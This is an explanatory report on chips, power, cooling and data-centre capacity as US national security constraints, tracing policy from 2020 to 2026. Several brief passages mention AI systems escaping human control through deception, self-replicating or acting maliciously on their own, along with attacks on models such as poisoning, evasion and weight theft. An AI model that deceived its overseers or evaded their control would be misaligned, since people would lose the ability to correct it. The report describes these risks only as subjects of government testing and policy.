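# Physical compute, energy and data-centre capacity as national security constraints on AI

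## What AI development needs: chips, power, cooling and buildings

The companies that develop artificial intelligence operate some of the largest industrial plants in the world. An advanced AI model needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, as much electricity as a city, cooling equipment, and buildings to house the hardware. Any of these can run short. Since about 2024, governments, especially the US government, have treated such shortages as limits on national power. Before then, security policy dealt with AI mainly as a source of misuse, bias and cyber risk.

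### Training, running and the machines that do both

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, and everything it does is arithmetic on them. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model's output is close to what its developers want. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, or processing capacity, which specialists measure in operations or chips.

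Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to perform them. The compute used to train the most capable models has grown about fivefold a year.

Training and inference load the electricity system differently. Training uses a great deal of energy at one location for a limited time, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Inference continues for as long as people use the model. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) adds that operators cannot easily move or scatter a training run, because its chips must exchange results in step, while copies of a finished model can run in several places at once. Training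 and inference have become somewhat harder to separate. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of raw data, took 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI. Later stages now take a significant amount too, and some consist largely of running the model and grading its answers.

The chips that do this work are called accelerators. They are built for the arithmetic of AI and perform thousands of similar multiplications at once, whereas an ordinary processor handles varied tasks a few at a time. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them made by the American company NVIDIA. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Manufacturers pack accelerators into cabinets called racks because the chips must pass data to one another quickly. The rack described in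 Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI* holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, and draws 135 kilowatts. Racks of 4–5 kilowatts are still the most common across the wider industry, according to a survey of several hundred operators (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 2026).

A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that houses the racks. Besides the computers, an AI site has three large systems: a substation that brings in electricity from the grid, backup generators (usually diesel), and a cooling plant that releases the heat to the outside air. Coolant runs through metal plates on the chips because air alone cannot remove the heat from racks this dense. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computer load, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12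 billion is for construction, land and utility works.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, used by the AI company Anthropic, draws 1,037 megawatts for its computers, the most of any known site, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 in Memphis draws less, at 946 megawatts, but has more compute, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s (an earlier NVIDIA GPU used as a common unit), compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. Megawatts are therefore a good guide to a site's size but only a rough guide to its compute.

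### Power and energy

Almost every document on the subject uses both megawatts and megawatt-hours, and confusing them leads to bad conclusions. Megawatts measure power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity at a given moment. Megawatt-hours measure energy, the total it uses over a period. In *Measuring electricity*, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts.

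A 600-megawatt site running at full capacity all year would use about 5.3 terawatt-hours. In practice it would use less, because AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts global data-centre consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, and projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. Those totals cover all data centres, most of which do other work besides AI.

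Annual energy use matters for fuel, emissions and bills, but whether a site can open depends on power, because a grid must match supply to demand at every moment. A region with ample electricity over the year may have none to spare on an August afternoon. Supply can also suddenly exceed demand. The Belfer Center's *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* describes how a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia in July 2024 caused 60 data centres to disconnect at once. This left the grid with 1,500 megawatts more than it could use, and operators had to make emergency adjustments to keep the failure from spreading. Because power is such an important constraint, builders usually describe a data centre by its megawatts rather than its floor area. Data-centre capacity here means the electrical load that a site can both power and cool.

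### How many chips can run

Suppose a site has a fixed supply of power, P. Some of it goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring before any computer receives it. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that the site takes in 1.2 watts for every watt of computing load. The computers therefore receive P / PUE. Dividing that by w, the power each accelerator needs together with its share of the server and the network, gives the number of accelerators the electricity can support. Two other limits apply, the number of chips on hand and the number the cooling plant can keep from overheating, and the lowest of the three sets the total:

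**accelerators in use = the smallest of (chips delivered, P / (PUE × w), chips the cooling can serve)**

The input that sets the total is the binding constraint. More of any other input adds nothing.

Suppose a company receives 500,000 chips for a site with 600 megawatts of power, ample cooling, a PUE of 1.2 and a w of 1.9 kilowatts per chip. The computers receive 500 megawatts, which is enough for about 263,000 chips, so the other 237,000 sit idle. At Epoch AI's average cost per gigawatt, the idle hardware would be worth nearly $12 billion. Another 100,000 chips would also sit idle, while lowering the PUE to 1.1 would bring about 24,000 more into use. Running all 500,000 would require 1,140 megawatts.

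Chips can just as easily be the limit. If only 200,000 arrived, the site would need 456 megawatts and the remaining 144 would go unused. Cooling can also be the limit, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers in satellite images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Cooling equipment of that capacity could serve at most about 111,000 chips at 1.9 kilowatts each, however much power the substation could deliver.

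The relation has no separate term for buildings, but two of its three terms, power and cooling, depend on them. Chips cannot run at a site until builders finish a hall and install the wiring and pipes that supply power and cooling.

Outside analysts use the same arithmetic to estimate what companies do not publish. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the cloud company Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Some were direct reports, and others were calculations from chips or cooling equipment. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The figures agree closely enough to trust the method for orders of magnitude and comparisons, but not for counting chips to within ten thousand.

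### What the terms hide

PUE is the quantity in the formula that operators report most often. The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced it in 2007, when the average in the Uptime Institute's survey was 2.50. Donnellan and colleagues report that the average had fallen to 1.52 by 2026, with most of the improvement coming before 2014. That average gives every facility equal weight, regardless of size or age. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.36 when larger facilities count for more, and Google reports 1.09 across its fleet for 2025.

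These are annual averages, but a site's power limit applies even on the hottest day, when cooling uses the most power. The formula should therefore use peak PUE, which Epoch AI assumes is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. PUE cannot fall below 1.0, the value for a site with no overhead, and even then 184,000 chips in the worked example would have no power. Better cooling can therefore reduce, but not close, the gap between the 600 megawatts available and the 1,140 needed.

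The value of w is less certain because it changes with every generation of hardware. Lenovo's 135-kilowatt rack holds 72 GPUs, which works out to 1.9 kilowatts per GPU and supports the figure in the example. But this leaves out shared equipment, such as the switches that connect racks. Epoch AI puts that extra load at 14%, based on an earlier NVIDIA design. If the same ratio holds here, w is closer to 2.1. NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, is already in full production, and NVIDIA bases its planning on 227 kilowatts per rack. That is 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, or about 3.6 with the shared equipment.

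| Illustrative case (500,000 chips delivered) | Chips that can run | Chips idle |
|---|---|---|
| 600 MW, PUE 1.2, w = 1.9 kW | 263,000 | 237,000 |
| PUE lowered to 1.1 | 287,000 | 213,000 |
| PUE at its floor of 1.0 | 316,000 | 184,000 |
| PUE 1.2, w = 2.1 kW (shared equipment included) | 238,000 | 262,000 |
| PUE 1.2, w = 3.6 kW (Vera Rubin) | 139,000 | 361,000 |
| Site power raised to 1,140 MW, w = 1.9 kW | 500,000 | 0 |

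The Vera Rubin row shows fewer chips for the same power because each GPU draws about 1.7 times as much as one from the previous generation, Blackwell. NVIDIA states that the new system can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs. If that is right, each GPU does four times the work, and a megawatt yields more than twice as much training. The formula counts only the chips in use, so estimating compute requires multiplying that count by the performance of each chip. For a country short of power, the efficiency of its chips may matter more than the number it can buy.

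The power rating is a planning figure, not a measurement. Operators traditionally reserve the full rated power for every rack, although the racks seldom all peak together. NVIDIA sells software that reallocates unused power, and advertises that it allows up to 40% more GPUs within the same site power. The full gain depends on a cooling system designed for coolant at 45°C, and NVIDIA concedes that training leaves less spare power than inference. Chips that have power may also be underused. In clusters shared by several customers, accelerators often work at 30–40% of capacity, according to *From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface. PUE does not measure this, so a half-idle site can have an excellent score.

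The relation applies to each site separately, so national totals can overstate how many chips a country can run. If one site has 300,000 chips and power for 100,000, and another has 100,000 chips and power for 300,000, the country has 400,000 chips and enough power for all of them, but only 200,000 can run. Trucks can move the idle chips to the second site if it has racks and cooling ready for them, but moving the spare power to the first site requires transmission lines.

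### Three senses of a national security constraint

Officials and analysts call these limits national security constraints, and they mean at least three different things by it.

The plainest constraint is a limit on how much AI a country can build or run. Cruzes argues that a country that has the hardware still cannot use it without power and cooling, and that skill in software does not remove this limit. The limit is tighter for countries that generate less power. Thirty gigawatts of AI data centres, the upper end of what Epoch AI expected the United States to need by late 2027, would take about 5% of average US power generation and around 25% of Japan's.

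A country may be well below its ceiling and still rely on a foreign supplier for chips, transformers or data centres. This second sense, dependence, concerns who can withhold supply. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares a dependent country to a state that flies from another state's aircraft carriers and may one day have nowhere to land. The paper proposes measuring AI sovereignty partly as the share of a nation's total compute that comes from its own sources, so a country with a great deal of compute could still score very low on that measure if nearly all of it came from abroad.

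The third sense is exposure to attack or disruption that could remove existing capacity. The IEA notes that data centres have come under attack in conflict zones. Concentrating capacity in a few sites adds to the risk. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database hold about a quarter of the total computer load of its 96 sites, though the database covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute.

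A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Importing chips or renting capacity abroad gives a country access to more computing power but makes it more dependent on foreign suppliers. Building one very large campus makes training simpler, but a single attack or storm could then do great damage.

A state may also impose such a limit on a rival. In Clancy and Naugle's model, each side tries to expand its own supply of accelerators, electricity, water and skilled workers while degrading the other's. The usual peacetime instrument is the export control, a legal limit on selling or supplying a technology to foreign buyers. Its effect depends on which resource is the rival's tightest limit. If the rival, as in the worked example, has 500,000 chips but power for only 263,000, cutting its deliveries to 300,000 changes nothing, while cutting them to 200,000 means it can run 63,000 fewer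 chips. A control on chip quality works differently, because a rival limited to less efficient chips gets less computing from every megawatt it has. That loss is greatest when power is already its tightest limit.

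## The earlier focus on misuse, bias and cyber risk

Until late 2023, US national security policy on AI dealt mostly with what the technology might do and much less with what it needed to run. Three documents set out most of that policy. In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for its own use of AI. A year later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise it and the president, published *The Final Report*. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which turned many of the earlier concerns into instructions with deadlines.

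| Document | Harm feared | Main instrument | Who had to act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department principles (2020) | Biased, unreliable or escalating military AI | Rules for design, testing and shutdown | Defense Department | Announcement archived, with no revocation stated |
| Commission report (2021) | Hostile use of AI; insecure or biased government systems | Recommendations | Congress, the president and the security agencies | Advisory, so there was nothing to revoke |
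| Order 14110 (2023) | Help with weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, discrimination | Compulsory reports and testing guidelines | Mainly Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Defense and Justice | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |

### Bias and failure in the government's own systems

In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five principles that call for military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Personnel stay answerable for what a system does, and the department tries to minimise unintended bias. Staff must understand a system's data and methods, test it for a stated use, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) records the announcement by Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence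 Center (JAIC). The principles cover both combat and non-combat work, according to JAIC's *AI Ethical Principles*.

The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory committee that drafted the principles, explained its reasoning in a long supporting paper, *AI Principles*. The Board expected its principle on bias to matter more in offices than on battlefields. Its main example was a model that helps choose officers for promotion. Such a model learns from past decisions, and if those decisions favoured one group, the model will probably favour it again. Amazon had already abandoned an experimental recruiting model because it preferred men, having learned from ten years of applications that came mostly from men. The Board wanted the department to check its data for such patterns and give personnel a way to dispute a model's output.

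It avoided the word "fair", which is common in civilian work on the subject, because armed forces seek an unfair advantage over their enemies. It also said that some bias is desirable, since a targeting system should lean towards combatants and away from civilians.

The Board also worried that if two sides' AI systems react to each other faster than people can follow, commanders may lose the time they need to find a diplomatic way out. It noted that stock exchanges halt trading when prices cross a preset limit, and suggested military equivalents: caps on the force a system may use, separation between AI systems used in cyber operations, or several layers of authorisation. The department softened the draft slightly when it adopted the principles. It replaced the Board's call for steps to "avoid" unintended bias with a commitment to steps to "minimize" it, and removed a specific reference to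 escalation but kept the general requirement for an off switch.

Reliability was a harder engineering problem. The military has long tested its weapons before fielding them, but a system that keeps learning in the field changes after it has passed its tests. The Board concluded that traditional methods were insufficient for such systems and that some checks would have to happen during operation. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* went further and called for an entirely new type of testing. It assigned the work to the Defense Department and to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would supply the standards and metrics. The Commission also found that only the Defense Department had a dedicated official for responsible AI, and it asked every department critical to national security to appoint one.

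In intelligence, border control and policing, the people at risk from a faulty system are often members of the public. NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* cites research that found facial recognition systems very accurate for white men but significantly less accurate for women and people of colour. A border agency using such a system would make more errors with travellers from those groups. Because no system is free of false matches, the Commission wanted people to be able to challenge decisions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) highlighted another Commission proposal, that Congress require the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to produce AI risk and impact assessments.

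### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

The Commission expected hostile states and criminals to use AI as well. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* describes five dangers: propaganda tailored to individuals, the harvesting of personal data to track or coerce people, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, and engineered pathogens. Most of these are existing threats that AI would strengthen. The Commission acknowledged that adversaries could already break into networks and interfere in elections without AI, but with it, software could find weak points and vary the attack automatically. The Commission proposed mostly organisational remedies, including a round-the-clock centre against foreign disinformation under the Director of National Intelligence, a joint centre for cyber defence, and an updated biodefence strategy.

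Attacks on AI systems were the least familiar of the five. An attacker can corrupt a model by slipping false examples into its training data, a technique called poisoning. Evasion alters the model's input instead, for instance by changing an image slightly so that the model misclassifies it. An attacker can also build a copy of a model by studying its outputs, or steal the model outright. A survey had found that only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The Commission recommended dedicated red teams, groups of testers who act as attackers and try to make a system fail.

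Order 14110 dealt with theft more directly. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, gets the trained model without paying to train it. The order required developers of the most capable models to tell the Commerce Department who held the weights and what physical and cyber protections were in place. It also required a study of models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove their safeguards.

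### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The order's central category was the "dual-use foundation model". A model fell into this category if it had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data, was useful for many purposes, and either performed well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws; and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

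Red teams were to test which models had these capabilities. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for the tests. In the same period, the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, had to plan tools for detecting nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. Developers had to report their test results to Commerce. Until NIST's guidelines were ready, they had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. The reporting requirement did not stop a company from releasing a model that tests had shown to be dangerously good at making weapons.

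The order also covered biological materials. A model can suggest a dangerous genetic sequence, but someone still has to obtain the DNA, usually from a company that makes it to order. The White House science office was to draw up a framework for screening DNA orders and customers, and federal agencies would then require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Homeland Security had to assess the wider CBRN danger, and its report appeared in June 2024. According to the summary in Axios' *DHS* (2024), AI lowers the barrier to designing new molecules and so raises the risk of chemical and biological attack, but it could also help investigators trace an attack to its source.

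In cyber policy too, the order treated AI as both a risk and a defence. It required agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess each year whether AI made their sectors easier to attack. It also required the Defense and Homeland Security departments to each run a trial using AI to find and help fix flaws in government software. The order's civil rights provisions continued the earlier work on bias and had the Justice Department coordinate enforcement against discrimination by automated systems.

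### Compute as a warning sign

Nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, and the government wanted to hear about dangerous models while companies were still planning them. The amount of compute is one of the few things a developer knows in advance. The Federal Register text therefore sets three interim thresholds, which applied until Commerce could define better ones:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations;
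- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations;
- any group of machines in one data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI.

The first and last of these fit together. A cluster exactly at the threshold, working at its theoretical maximum, would complete a reportable training run in under a fortnight:

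**10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days**

At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, the run would take 29 days. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so about 100,000 of them would reach the cluster threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about five times the training threshold.

A separate provision directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce determined which models had that potential, the order used compute as a proxy. It presumed that a model had the potential if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster of the size given above.

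Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's ability. Better training methods can produce the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold catches fewer capable models as methods improve. The order partly allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update its definitions regularly. It also set the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one, because a small specialised model might be dangerous.

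Executive Order 14110 required the owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw well over 100 megawatts, but owners did not have to report where that electricity came from or whether the grid could supply more. The legal basis for collecting this information was the Defense Production Act, which also lets the government pay for industrial capacity.

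President Donald Trump revoked the order through Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (notes to the US Code, CustomsMobile). The revocation did not by itself cancel everything agencies had done under the order. Three days later, Order 14179 required officials to review all of those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI (Federal Register, 2025). The new order also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias", whereas the earlier documents had addressed bias in the sense of discrimination against people.

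The status of the 2020 principles is less clear. The Department of Defense now keeps its announcement of them in a historical collection, with a notice that some of the information may be outdated, but this does not amount to a revocation.

### Chips were already on the agenda

Planners also considered hardware before 2024. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) devoted a chapter to microelectronics and urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chips. It recommended rebuilding domestic manufacturing and placing targeted export controls on chipmaking equipment. In *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021), the Semiconductor Industry Association welcomed the Commission's call for $35 billion in additional federal support, which its member companies were likely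 to receive.

The Commission's vice-chair, Bob Work, was already warning about dependence on a foreign supplier. In remarks republished by the consultancy WestExec, he said that the United States was two generations ahead of China in advanced hardware but only 110 miles from falling two behind, because so much of that hardware came from Taiwan. Washington acted on part of the programme in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

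Order 14110 also touched on hardware, mostly as a competition issue, because a few large companies might control the supply. It described chips as critical to AI and told the Commerce Department to use the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing, to help start-ups and small firms. It also launched a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing they could not otherwise afford.

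The Commission listed AI's requirements as talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration, but did not list power or sites separately. Order 14110 treated the grid as something AI might endanger or improve. It directed the Energy Department to report on how AI could help with the planning, permitting, investment and operation of the grid, and to develop models that would speed up environmental reviews. It did not direct the department to find out how much power AI itself would need.

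The later change was therefore partly one of emphasis, as the supply of chips moved from one chapter among sixteen towards the centre of policy. Planners also began to count power, cooling and building sites as strategic resources alongside chips.

Other governments had similar priorities in 2023. Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. UK Government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had reached an agreement there. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) singles out deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, as well as disinformation. It includes bias among its broader concerns. Its signatories made non-binding promises of shared research, better safety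 tests and more openness from developers. The declaration does not mention the supply of chips or electricity, and it mentions energy only as a field in which AI might do good.

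## How physical capacity entered US national security documents, 2024 to 2026

Order 14110 had also instructed President Biden's staff to prepare a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, is the first of five documents that treat electricity and building sites for AI as security concerns alongside chips. The last dates from June 2026. Four of the five bind federal agencies, though any later president can cancel them, and the other is a plan with no legal force. President Trump has since cancelled both documents that Biden signed.

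### Both agendas in one memorandum

NSM-25 starts from the observation that current AI depends heavily on computing. The White House concluded that to keep its lead, the United States had to go on developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing facilities. The memorandum's instructions were modest. Whenever the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the intelligence agencies planned or renovated a computing facility, they had to consider whether large-scale AI would be useful to their work. The White House chief of staff's office was told to coordinate faster permitting for AI infrastructure and for the clean power plants, transmission lines and fibre-optic links that support it, but was given no deadline.

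AI's demand for electricity comes up only once. The director of the National Economic Council, who coordinates economic policy for the president, had 180 days to organise an assessment of the American AI industry's competitive advantages and the risks to them. The assessment "could include" the design, manufacture and packaging of chips, as well as computing resources "and the associated electricity requirements". Because these topics were optional, the director could have met the deadline without any estimate of how much power AI would need.

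NSM-25 gave the intelligence agencies a firmer order, with 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies and several departments then had to keep reducing those risks. The order addressed dependence and exposure to attack, not how much computing the country could run. NSM-25 did not specify which parts of the supply chain counted, so the list may or may not have included transformers and cooling equipment. Both 180-day deadlines fell on 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

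The older concerns, testing and risk, fill about five of the document's 21 pages, while computing infrastructure fills less than one. The AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (those near the highest capability of their time) before their release. Testers would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, or act maliciously on their own. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. Companies could decline the institute's tests, but Order 14110 required them to report the results of their own.

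Security policy still covered bias as well. The voluntary tests were to cover discrimination where appropriate, and agencies had to watch for it in the AI they used for defence, intelligence and law enforcement. NSM-25 also called for a public framework that would prohibit some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others. Physical capacity was therefore at first a small addition to a security policy that also dealt with misuse, bias and cyber risk.

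NSM-25 probably fell within Trump's review of actions taken under Executive Order 14110, because it carried out one of that order's instructions. But it remained in force for the first sixteen months of his second term.

### Federal sites with conditions attached

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), which deals directly with physical capacity. The order gives two security reasons for building at home: to keep adversaries from obtaining powerful AI systems, and to avoid relying on other countries' infrastructure. It describes AI's electricity and computing needs as already vast and about to surge. It defines "AI infrastructure" as data centres together with the power generation, storage and transmission that serve them.

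The main remedy was federal land, which private companies would lease. The timetable was short:

- **28 February 2025:** the Defense and Energy departments each identify at least three suitable sites, if possible.
- **31 March 2025:** the departments invite proposals from developers.
- **30 June 2025:** they announce the winners.
- **End of 2025:** agencies aim to issue all construction permits.
- **1 January 2026:** target date for starting construction.
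- **31 December 2027:** target date for running at full capacity.

The departments were to favour sites close to high-voltage lines, which would minimise new transmission work. The Interior Department had to look for land for the power plants, preferably near lines with at least a gigawatt of spare capacity.

Developers had to obtain enough new clean power to cover a site's planned needs, and match its use hour by hour. This is stricter than the usual annual accounting, under which a company whose site uses four terawatt-hours a year can buy that much solar power and still rely on gas plants every night. The order also required that the power be deliverable to the site. Nuclear, geothermal, solar, wind and hydroelectric power qualified, as did fossil-fuel plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. In practice, the 2027 target narrowed the choice, since a new nuclear plant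 would have taken much longer than three years.

Developers also had to pay for any transmission lines their sites needed, disclose their investors, and follow federal standards for protecting buildings, equipment and model weights. They had to buy an appropriate share of their most advanced chips from American factories, or draw up a plan to start using such chips. They also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help evaluate the national security risks of the models they developed or ran on the site.

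Under NSM-25, a company could refuse to have its models tested, but Order 14141 required companies that wanted federal land to cooperate with model evaluations. The government was using the shortage of good sites to gain some influence over the misuse of AI. These terms applied only to federal sites, so a developer with private land and its own grid connection could ignore them all.

Order 14141 also required the Energy Department to publish yearly forecasts of supply and demand for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power lines and the machines that use it. The department could buy transformers and sell them later, so that American manufacturers would have enough assured demand to justify expanding their factories. The Commerce Department had to report on supply-chain risks to data centres and the power systems that supply them.

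Order 14141 was the only document in the series to deal with cooling in any detail. It called for research into more efficient cooling and airflow, and for a voluntary challenge to industry to use less electricity and water. The challenge's goal for data centres on federal sites was a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.1.

The order lasted 190 days. Trump revoked it after the deadline for choosing developers, but before the target dates for permits and construction.

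### Faster permits without the conditions

The next two documents both date from 23 July 2025. The first is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. Officials prepared it over 180 days, as Order 14179 required, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The plan's three signatories included Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

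Infrastructure is one of the plan's three "pillars". The White House justifies this by saying that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The claim about America is exaggerated, since the United States generates about twice as much electricity as it did in the mid-1970s, although output grew very little for more than a decade after 2007. China's output has grown faster in recent years, which explains why the plan makes electricity a condition of AI "dominance".

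Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, and the plan's proposals for the grid are consistent with that declaration. The plan recommends preventing power plants from closing too early, using backup generators, and finding ways for large customers to cut their demand at critical times. It also recommends faster grid connections for "dispatchable" plants, which operators can turn up or down as needed. It proposes making federal land available for data centres and easing their environmental reviews. The plan also supports American chip factories and tighter export controls, including technology to check that advanced chips have not ended up in a rival country.

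The plan's proposals for the armed forces include building data centres secure enough to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments, and signing agreements with cloud companies that would give the Defense Department priority access to computing in a national emergency. These agreements would change who gets to use existing chips in an emergency without increasing the national supply.

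Misuse remained a concern. The plan's final part, reproduced in full in AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the government test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It also recommends that all institutions with federal research funding buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement rather than voluntary promises. The plan also calls for a new centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about threats to AI systems.

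The plan has no counterpart to NSM-25's tests for discrimination, and it addresses bias only in the different sense that Order 14179 had given the term. It recommends that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias". It also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

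These recommendations were nonbinding policy goals, according to McDermott's *White House releases 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. But on the day the plan was released, Trump turned some of its infrastructure proposals into binding instructions by signing Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

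Order 14318 offers help to "qualifying projects", and a project can qualify in any of four ways:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load;
- it protects national security;
- one of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

The order defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so every data centre that meets the definition qualifies automatically. At Epoch AI's average cost per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt data centre would also cost about $3.8 billion, well above the order's $500 million threshold. The threshold therefore matters mainly for the other eligible projects, such as chip factories, power plants and transmission lines.

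Order 14110 required owners of computing clusters above a certain size to report them to the government. With 2023 chips, a cluster that large would also have passed the 100-megawatt mark. In 2025, the builder of a similar cluster could ask the government for faster permits and financial support.

The support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy a producer's output). The order also narrows the reach of the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions before approving them. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the funding alone does not trigger a review. The Environmental Protection Agency must look for polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse, and the Defense Department may lease out land on military bases.

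Order 14318 revoked Order 14141. It kept the leasing of federal land in a new form but dropped the clean-power requirement, the security standards and the agreement on model evaluation. Its list of eligible power equipment covers gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, and does not mention wind or solar. National security, which Order 14141 gave as a reason to impose duties on developers, became one of the grounds on which they can get help.

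Trump kept the tests for dangerous capabilities but separated them from the construction of data centres. Order 14318 does not mention misuse, bias or cyber risk, but the Action Plan, released the same day, shows that the government was still concerned about misuse.

How much computing capacity the order adds depends on what is delaying each project. Dropping the clean-power condition gives developers a wider choice of energy sources. Faster reviews help where a federal permit is the last obstacle, but neither change helps a developer who has a permit and is still waiting for a transformer.

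### Computing for the security agencies

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers how the armed forces and intelligence agencies obtain and use AI. The White House complained that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text supports constitutional rights and privacy in words only.

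NSPM-11's main provision on physical capacity gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days to produce a roadmap for getting every part of the "national security enterprise" adequate access to advanced computing. The roadmap should include new high-security computing facilities and a test range where agencies can try out AI for security work. The memorandum does not define "adequate" or give a figure in chips or megawatts, and the facilities depend on funding from Congress.

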